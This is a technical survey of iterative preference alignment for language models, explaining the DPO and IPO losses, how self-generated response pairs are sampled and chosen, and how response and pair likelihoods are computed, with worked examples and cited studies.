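# Likelihoods of self-generated response pairs in iterative preference alignment of language models

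## Background: preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

Preference alignment is a stage of training that adjusts a language model using comparisons between possible answers. It usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. A judge marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the other. In the iterative version, the model being trained writes the responses, and after each round of training the updated model writes the next batch. A language model defines a probability distribution over text, so anyone with its parameters can compute how likely it was to produce each response. These likelihoods enter the training loss, and they can also help developers choose pairs and detect when training is going wrong.

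The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete response $y$ gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the resulting distribution over all responses to a prompt the policy. Response probabilities are very small (200 tokens with probability one half each give about $6 \times 10^{-61}$), so practitioners add log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities.

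A response pair consists of two responses to one prompt, the chosen response $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "loser"). The judge that labels them may be a person, a program that checks answers, another language model prompted to grade, or a reward model, which is a network trained to output a score. Comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to give an answer a consistent mark out of ten.

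### From scores to preferences

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of this work starts from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and the chance that one response beats another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

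The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change these chances, and the derivation below depends on this.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. For any three responses, the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ of A against B, B against C, and C against A must sum to zero, where $p$ is the probability that the first response in each pair is preferred. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, no set of scores fits, even though all three comparisons agree with the ranking A, B, C. Cyclic preferences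 violate the condition more obviously. A larger network does not help, because the limitation comes from giving each response a single score.

### KL divergence

Pushing a model toward high scores without restraint tends to wreck it, because the judge is reliable only on the sort of text it has seen. Training therefore penalises distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

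$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm in the sum is the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy.

Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of $0.9\log 1.8 + 0.1\log 0.2 \approx 0.37$, using natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions here gives 0.51.

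### Deriving the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, begins from the same goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

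$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The number $\beta > 0$ is the regularisation strength, and a larger value holds the policy closer to the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

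Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. In the two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the even split becomes 0.88 to 0.12.

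As a recipe the formula is useless for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The reward is now $\beta$ times a log-ratio, which is easy to compute, plus a term that is not. That awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Write $h^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of response $y$ under $\pi^*$, which is the first logarithm in the formula above. Then

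$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h^*(y_w) - h^*(y_l)]\big).$$

In the example, the two log-ratios are 0.57 and −1.43. Their difference is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta = 0.5$ recovers the reward difference of 1.

What remains is ordinary maximum likelihood. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown optimum, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ until the observed labels are as probable as possible. With $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of response $y$ under $\pi_\theta$, the DPO loss is

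$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The sigmoid term is the label likelihood, the probability that the model implies for the observed label. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, every label likelihood is one half and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable.

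Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat RLHF with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO was also far simpler to run, which probably contributed as much to its adoption as these results did.

### Hard labels and the IPO loss

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this holds even when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, provided that some finite set of scores fits the labels best. Real datasets often do not meet this condition. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ every time, the best-fitting score difference is infinite and the optimal policy gives $y_2$ a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$,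 so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer works.

This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous. Most pairs receive only one label, which always looks unanimous. Even with three independent labels on a pair that people would split 80 to 20, all three agree about half the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less in practice because its reward model underfits, which keeps the scores from growing towards infinity. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also finds that the two methods can have different optima. In its counterexample, a policy with a slightly wider gap between chosen and rejected responses than the RLHF optimum has a lower DPO loss, so the RLHF optimum does not minimise that loss.

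The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the sigmoid with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The symbols are as before (the original IPO paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$). The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, though by less and less. The IPO loss is smallest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$, and it rises equally on either side. This target gap is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta = 1$. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the same one is always preferred. DPO then pushes the probability of the preferred response towards 1 for any $\beta$, whereas the IPO optimum is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$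 and 0.62 at $\beta = 1$.

Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained toy policies over three actions. At every regularisation strength they tried, DPO drove any action that beat all the others to probability 1 and any action that never won to probability 0. The second case matters more for language models, because there are so many possible responses that a given one typically appears in the data only once, and if it lost that comparison, it has never won. These toy experiments don't show how much the effect harms a large network when training is stopped early.

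The target for the gap differs between sources, which matters when comparing implementations. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, multiplies the gap by $\beta$ and sets the target to 1/2, which gives the same solution. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use the scaled gap with a target of 1, which amounts to halving $\beta$.

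### The loop of rounds

Nothing in either loss specifies where the pairs come from. In iterative training the current policy supplies them, and one cycle of sampling, labelling and training is a round:

```
policy    <- supervised fine-tuned model
reference <- frozen copy of policy

for round = 1 to T:
    pairs <- empty list
    for each prompt x in this round:
        sample K responses to x from policy
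        ask the judge to score or compare them
        add (x, chosen, rejected) to pairs
    train policy on pairs against reference (DPO or IPO loss)
    optional: reference <- frozen copy of policy

return policy
```

The optional last step is a reference refresh, which makes each round measure distance from the previous round's model rather than from the original model.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, ran a version of this loop on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to form each pair. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 and kept the same reference model throughout. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, the length-corrected win rate was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after DPO on a fixed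 dataset and 31.3% after iterative DPO. The gain from iterating is large, but the score depends on how the evaluator is configured, and the same iterated model scored 37.2% under another configuration.

### From fixed datasets to fresh samples

Training in rounds is older than DPO. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, traces it to work on summarisation in 2020. The review explains that when a reward model is trained on the starting model's responses, its training data includes few very good ones, so its scores become unreliable as the policy improves. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a roughly weekly cycle at Anthropic in which crowdworkers compared responses from the newest models and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy on the results. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting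 models. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta did much the same for Llama 2 in 2023, mixing new human labels with about 1.5 million existing open-source comparisons.

DPO at first moved practice towards training on fixed datasets. In the method described in the 2023 paper, responses are sampled once from the reference model and labelled by people, and the policy is trained on that set. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets where they could. Many open-source projects did, often with responses written by stronger proprietary models. But a policy can change a lot during training. Dong and colleagues note that in the Anthropic runs the ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. Pairs collected before training therefore contain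 very little information about the responses such a policy produces.

From late 2023, researchers combined the DPO loss with the older practice of sampling new responses from the model. They mostly used automated judges because human labels are slow and expensive. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gave a theoretical account of this approach in December 2023. In January 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* replaced the outside judge with the model itself, which graded its own responses. In June 2024, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* cited several results in which further DPO on a fixed dataset produced a worse policy than another round on new responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most extreme version, online DPO, as sampling and judging new pairs at every training step.

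Fixed and borrowed pairs are still used. In one training stage described in *Thomson* (2026), a pool of open models answers each prompt and the best answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either the runner-up or the answer of the model in training, if that answer ranked third or lower. The second option keeps part of the data on-policy, meaning sampled from the model that is learning from it. Whether a pair is on-policy depends on which model is training on it. The research institute Ai2 built 378,301 pairs on-policy for its OLMo 2 1B model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) then trained a series of other models on the same pairs, which were off-policy for all of them.

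## Sampling responses and choosing which two to compare

In each round, the policy writes N responses to each prompt, and only two of them become a training pair. Developers usually drop the pair if the two responses are identical or tied. Training then pushes the policy towards everything that distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one, including differences nobody meant to teach. If the chosen response is more accurate and has more bullet points, the policy moves towards both accuracy and bullet points.

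### Prompts, temperature and the number of samples

Developers often take prompts from public collections and throw away the answers that came with them. Dong and colleagues drew on six such collections.

The next setting is the sampling temperature $T$. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$, the responses are draws from the policy. At $T = 0.7$, two token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.88 and 0.12. Lower temperatures give fewer incoherent responses but also more similar ones, and two near-copies provide very little training signal. Lowering the temperature also changes the draw likelihood, the probability that the procedure produces a particular pair. Sampling software often discards the least likely tokens as well (top-p and top-k), which has a similar effect.

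Dong and colleagues sampled half the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, with no such cut-off and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They dropped pairs whose best and worst responses were the same. The paper gives N as 8 in its explanation of the method and 16 in its description of the data, so anyone reproducing the recipe would need to check the released code. Pairing best with worst comes from a theoretical algorithm with two policies, one that exploits what has been learned from the labels and one that explores where the reward is most uncertain. That uncertainty has no formula outside linear models, so taking the best and worst of N is a practical substitute that makes the two responses as different as the samples allow.

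The table shows the effect of N, using invented scores for a single prompt. Each row keeps the responses from the row above and adds new ones. The last column gives the average gap, in standard deviations, when scores follow a normal distribution.

| N | Scores added | Best | Worst | Gap | Average gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1, 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.0, 4.8 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
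| 8 | 6.6, 8.2, 5.9, 3.5 | 8.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 6.4, 5.1, 7.5, 8.6, 4.4, 5.7, 6.8, 3.1 | 8.6 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Doubling N doubles the compute needed for sampling, but each doubling widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores by less than the one before. Part of the gap comes from judge error, because the highest score tends to go to a response that the judge overrates and the lowest to one that it underrates. If judge error accounts for half the variance in normally distributed scores, it also accounts for half the gap on average, whatever N is.

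Even when N is large, the best and worst of N samples stay fairly close to the policy. Dong and colleagues cite a bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ on the KL divergence between the best of N samples and the policy that generated them. The bound is 1.2 for N = 8 and 1.8 for N = 16, and by symmetry it also holds for the worst of N.

### Reward models, answer checkers and self-grading

A reward model scores each response separately, so ranking 16 responses takes 16 evaluations. A judge that reads two responses at a time would need 120 evaluations to compare every pair. Dong and colleagues chose a reward model partly for this reason, although a pairwise judge trained on the same data was more accurate on the reasoning comparisons in the RewardBench test set (94.7% against 86.4%). Llama 3 8B, given only a grading prompt, scored 73.5% on reasoning. On the harder chat comparisons it scored 44.3%, which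 is worse than guessing, while the reward model and the trained pairwise judge both scored about 65%.

Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring of N samples amplifies the reward model's biases. In the same experiments, the correlation between score and response length was only 0.06, yet the trained policy wrote much longer answers than the model it started from. Subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character cut the average length by 42% and raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.3% to 38.1%. The penalty also lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark without a length correction, from 29.1% to 22.1%. With a worse reward model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.19 with length, three rounds of training reached only 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, below the 22.5% that DPO had reached on a fixed dataset.

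For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. The length and confidence of the response don't affect the result. However, the program accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, and it can't evaluate responses to requests for advice or a poem.

The third option is to prompt a language model to grade the responses. The best-known example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Yuan and colleagues used the same model as policy and judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written instructions and on examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and graded them out of 5 against a written rubric. They paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest and discarded the prompt if those two scores were equal. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of DPO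 and 20.4% after two. The model's agreement with human rankings also improved a little. This was the more surprising result because it suggests that the judge can improve along with the policy. But the responses also grew much longer, and these win rates are not corrected for length.

Self-grading seems to need a capable model. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to Mistral-7B in *Just Say What You Want*, the model gave more than 80% of about 60,000 responses a grade of 4 out of 5. If grades were independent, four responses to a prompt would all tie at least 41% of the time. They replace the judge by asking the policy for one response that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves 3, and they label the first as chosen. In later rounds they raise the lower target to 5 and then 9 to make the comparison harder. The method reached a length-corrected win rate of 34.5% on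 AlpacaEval 2, but the response written for the higher score isn't guaranteed to be the better one. The policy also writes both responses under instructions that are missing from the training prompt, so they are not quite samples from the distribution being trained.

A simpler remedy for ties is to average the judge's possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) do this in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, where they restrict the judge to one token, a digit from 1 to 5. A judge that puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 5 thus gives 4.3. Other methods skip the grading prompt and take the label from the policy's own log-probabilities.

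### Pairing rules

Two random draws take the least computation to produce and show how the policy usually behaves, but the two responses are often about equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the better response only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, so almost half of such labels favor the worse response. A difference of 4 raises this to 98%. This is the main argument for pairing the best response with the worst, although that requires N judgements per prompt, while a random pair requires one comparison.

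With an answer checker, the natural pair is one correct and one incorrect response. Such a pair exists only if the policy produces both kinds. When each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that N = 8 responses include both a correct and an incorrect one is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. The chance is also low for very easy problems, because few responses are incorrect. Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HS-STAR*, sampled 100 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and sorted the problems by accuracy. Training only on problems with accuracy between 12.5% and 87.5% did 0.2 points better than training on all of them, whereas training only on the easier or only on the harder ones did much worse.

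Drawing 100 solutions to every problem takes too much compute in practice, so a two-stage procedure replaces it. The sampling budget averages eight solutions per problem. The policy first writes three for each problem, and those problems that look neither hopeless nor already solved share the rest of the budget. If half the problems qualify, each of those gets ten more attempts. After three rounds, DeepSeek-Math-7B averaged 24.7% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 22.5% with ordinary iterative DPO and the same sampling budget. On two Qwen models, the gains over the best alternative were 1.4 and 1.8 points.

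The fourth approach is to choose pairs for the information that their labels would provide. It makes most sense when people do the labelling, since extra responses are then cheap and labels are not. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool and decide which pairs to label before anyone has labelled any. For each pair, let the vector $g$ record how the scaled gap between the two log-ratios responds to a small change in each parameter. A sampling design $D$ says how often to pick each pair, and $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over its picks. The Fisher information matrix $I$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy's response probabilities. With enough labels, and with high probability, the DPO policy falls short of the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective by at most a constant times

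$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is the (pseudo-)inverse of $\Sigma_D$. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible optimal policies, for any method of learning from the labels. The trace is therefore the right quantity to minimise.

For example, suppose there are two parameters and each pair gives information about only one of them. The first parameter matters four times as much to the policy, so $I$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the first parameter, the trace is $4/q + 1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 10, while the best split sends two thirds of the labels to the first parameter and gives 9. Pairs of near-identical responses have $g$ close to zero, so they give almost no information about either parameter.

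The exact formula requires the optimal parameters, which are unknown before training, so Han and colleagues substitute those of the reference model. In their synthetic tests, this came close to the ideal design. Picking responses according to their probability under the reference model, which is roughly equivalent to drawing two at random, performed poorly and in one test hardly improved with more labels. Their tests on real language models are encouraging but limited. With GPT-2-large and 175 prompts of film-review text, choosing one pair from eight responses gave a better balance of reward and KL divergence than comparing an arbitrary two. For Pythia-2.8B, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 existing pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As judged by GPT-4.1, the resulting model's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses more often than did those of a model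 trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. An arbitrary subset is a weak baseline, and the theory assumes that the policy class contains the optimum, which may hold only approximately for a large network.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared more of the rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from 30 open models to the UltraFeedback prompts, used each rule to form about 60,000 pairs, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The table shows the improvement in percentage points, first in the mean score on four benchmarks after DPO, then on RewardBench 2 when the pairs are used to train a reward model instead.

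| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | After DPO | As reward-model data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best against worst | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Widest gap under optimistic estimates | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Highest against lowest plausible score | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The two rules in the fourth and fifth rows predict scores with a set of small networks, whose disagreement measures uncertainty, and then send only two responses to the judge. They match or slightly beat best against worst with a fifteenth of the judging, although every model still has to generate its response. Always treating the large Qwen model's answer as the better one needs no judge and gives the highest DPO score, but the resulting pairs are poor data for training reward models.

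These averages combine very different results across benchmarks. Pairing the best response with the worst raised scores by 28.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on TruthfulQA but lowered instruction following by 1.6 points, whereas random pairs raised it by 2.8. The ranking of pairing methods also depends on the loss function. With enough data, random pairs did far better with IPO than with DPO.

The poor result for the most uncertain comparison need not contradict Han and colleagues, because the two criteria differ. When two answers are equally strong, it can be very uncertain which one wins, but settling it may barely change the policy. The trace criterion counts only uncertainty that affects the policy's probabilities. It is not yet known whether this criterion would beat pairing the best response with the worst on a large language model.

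### A wide gap or a plausible pair

A wide quality gap makes the label reliable, but responses that differ a lot in quality usually differ in many other ways. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the two considerations in one number, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference in reward, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair with $r_\Delta = 0.03$, $e_\Delta = 350$ and $p_\Delta = 50$ has a DCRM about 20% higher than a pair with $r_\Delta = 0.04$, $e_\Delta = 500$ and $p_\Delta = 150$, despite its smaller reward difference. The paper's reward model gives average differences of a few hundredths, where the sigmoid is nearly linear. With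 a larger-scale reward model, the sigmoid would compress the larger differences in the numerator, which could change how the same pairs rank.

They trained small chat models on responses to 60,000 prompts from several sources. Llama 2 7B began with a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 12.6%. Training on pairs of its own responses raised this to 22.4%, while pairs with one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B raised it to only 14.1%, or 13.3% when the Gemma response was always labelled as chosen. Llama 3.2 1B instead did best on pairs written entirely by Gemma, reaching 24.6% against 22.8% with its own pairs. The two responses in a Gemma pair were also closer in log-probability under the Llama model than the two in its own pairs. Across datasets, the improvement in win rate correlated more strongly with average DCRM (0.59) than with the reward difference alone (0.43).

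Huang and Goyal then used DCRM as a pairing rule, picking the highest-scoring pair among five of the policy's own responses. For Llama 3.2, this reduced the average reward difference by 15% and the log-probability difference by 47% compared with pairing the best response against the worst, and the win rate rose from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama 2, the win rate was 22.4% with either rule. Removing the reward term for Llama 2 lowered the win rate to 14.8%, because the rule then picks the two most similar responses. Removing the log-probability term changed little, perhaps because edit distances averaged over 400 in that dataset and log-probability differences only about 32.

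The preference data for Apertus 1.5, a family of open Swiss models, are at the other extreme. For one training stage, Xu and colleagues collected responses from 24 models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters and paired the best with the worst for each prompt. This produced 245,898 pairs, with a mean score of 4.90 out of 5 for the chosen responses and 1.13 for the rejected ones. The margin was at least two points in 97.9% of pairs and at least three in 93.4%. Three small models generated 73% of the rejected responses. The judge, Qwen3-235B, also generated 21.6% of the chosen responses, so it may have favoured its own. According to the Apertus report, Melikidze and colleagues found this pairing rule to be the strongest, but three other rules had a higher mean score after DPO in Melikidze and colleagues' main comparison.

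Pairs like these contain very few labelling mistakes, but the policy might never have written either response. Lowering a rejected response's log-probability from −600 to −620 improves the DPO loss and has no visible effect on what the model generates. A rejected response that the policy produces one time in eight is a mistake worth correcting. However, a policy's own samples don't include an answer far better than anything it writes, and as the samples become more alike over the rounds, the gap between the best and worst narrows.

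The Apertus developers trained their 70-billion-parameter model on wide-margin pairs first and then on self-generated pairs, and trained the 8-billion one on self-generated pairs only. For the self-generated pairs, they sampled 12 responses per prompt from the smaller model and 8 from the larger one, to save computation. They also compared the two kinds of pair in a trial on the larger model, starting from its reinforcement-learning checkpoint. The wide-margin pairs gave a slightly higher overall average (56.1% against 55.5%), mostly because of a big lead on chat benchmarks (39.5% against 24.2%), and doubled the length of responses that had become too short. Self-generated pairs did better on instruction following (88.5% against 84.1%) and cut degenerate outputs from 10.6% to 2.2%, while the wide-margin pairs left them unchanged. The two runs also used different regularisation and a different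 form of the loss, so the pairs may not explain the whole difference.

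## Computing the likelihood of a response and of a pair

For each pair, the training software computes the log-probability of each response under both the policy and the reference model, which gives four values. It uses the same short procedure for all four. Mistakes in this procedure are easy to miss because the loss usually keeps falling despite them.

### One pass through the model

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the tokens of a response $y$. The last of them is the end token, a special token that the model emits to stop. The chain rule of probability gives

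$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

This sum is the sequence log-probability. Writing a response takes one run of the model per token, since each token depends on the ones before it. Scoring a finished response takes a single run, because the whole text is already there and the model can predict the next token at every position in parallel:

```
tokens <- formatted prompt + response + end token
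logp   <- log-probabilities from one run of the model over tokens
total  <- 0
for each position i in the response, end token included:
    total <- total + logp[i-1][tokens[i]]
return total
```

The index is $i-1$ because the output at each position predicts the next token. Leaving out the prompt's tokens is called masking.

Suppose the prompt asks for the largest animal and the response is "The blue whale". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

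| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| blue | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| whale | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| end token | 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Whole response | 0.09 | −2.408 |

Without the end token, the total would be −1.022, which corresponds to a probability of 0.36 that a response starts with "The blue whale", whether or not it continues. A response cut off at the length limit has no end token, so its total gives the probability that a response starts with that text. Appending an end token that the model never produced can add a large negative term.

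Forgetting to mask the prompt does not change the DPO loss, because the prompt's log-probability is included in the totals for both responses and cancels when the loss takes their difference. The mistake does distort per-token averages and any log-probabilities recorded for single responses.

DPO uses only the totals. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead treats every token as a separate decision and compares the two responses step by step. Once the responses diverge, tokens at the same position follow different text, so the method needs a correction factor at each step to account for the difference. Whole responses need no such correction because they follow the same prompt.

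### Sums and averages

A token's log-probability is never positive, so long responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, found a correlation of −0.69 between a response's length and its log-probability under the reference model. To compare responses of different lengths, researchers usually divide the total by the number of tokens, which is called length normalisation.

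Total and average log-probability can rank responses differently. "The blue whale" has four tokens, with a total of −2.408 and an average of −0.602. A longer answer of eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total of −2.853 and an average of −0.357. The short answer has the higher total (a probability of 0.090 against 0.058), but the long one has the higher average (a geometric mean token probability of 0.70 against 0.55).

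The total log-probability is the right quantity for DPO because its derivation requires the probability of the exact response. The average per token measures how predictable the text is, and it has its own bias. In both of these examples, each extra token with a probability of 0.95 lowers the total by 0.05 but raises the average. Repetitive text is very predictable, so it can have a very high average.

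Length also affects log-ratios. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 100-token response rises by 1 and that of a 400-token response by 4. The SimPO loss uses per-token average log-probabilities and no reference model. When Shen and colleagues trained with it over several rounds, the resulting models produced much longer responses than those trained with the other losses they tried, so length normalisation alone doesn't stop responses from growing.

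### The likelihood of a pair

"The likelihood of a pair" can mean two very different things. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write out the probability of a labelled example. For a given prompt $x$, the probability of drawing response $a$, then independently drawing response $b$, and then seeing $a$ win is

$$\pi(a \mid x)\;\pi(b \mid x)\;p^*(a \succ b \mid x),$$

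where $p^*$ is the true probability that $a$ is preferred. The two factors of $\pi$ describe the sampling. Since the same pair can arise in either order, the draw likelihood of two distinct responses is $2\,\pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(b \mid x)$. The label likelihood, the sigmoid term in the DPO loss, is the trained model's own estimate of the last factor.

If two responses have log-probabilities of −107.8 and −110.4, their draw likelihood is about $3 \times 10^{-95}$, so sampling the same pair again is practically impossible. The label likelihood is one half while the policy still equals the reference model. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response to −106.8 and lowers that of the rejected one to −114.4, the log-ratios are 1 and −4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the label likelihood is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. The draw likelihood stays the same because it is computed under the policy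 that generated the responses.

Choosing the best and worst of N samples changes the draw likelihood. Write $F(y)$ for the share of the policy's samples that score lower than $y$, and assume that no two responses tie. For $w$ to be the best and $l$ the worst, one of the N draws must be $w$, one of the remaining $N-1$ must be $l$, and all the others must score in between. This gives approximately

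$$N(N-1)\,\pi(w \mid x)\,\pi(l \mid x)\,\big[F(w) - F(l)\big]^{N-2}.$$

The formula is approximate because it doesn't treat repeated draws of $w$ or $l$ exactly, but the error is small when each has a tiny probability. For N = 8, with $w$ at the 95th percentile and $l$ at the 5th, the factor multiplying $\pi(w \mid x)\,\pi(l \mid x)$ is $56 \times 0.9^6$, or about 30, compared with 2 for a random pair. The table gives the factor for other cases.

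| Percentiles of $w$ and $l$ | Random pair | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th and 1st | 2 | 50 | 181 |
| 95th and 5th | 2 | 30 | 55 |
| 75th and 25th | 2 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

With 16 samples, a pair of responses at the 75th and 25th percentiles has almost no chance of being selected, even though their difference in quality is ordinary.

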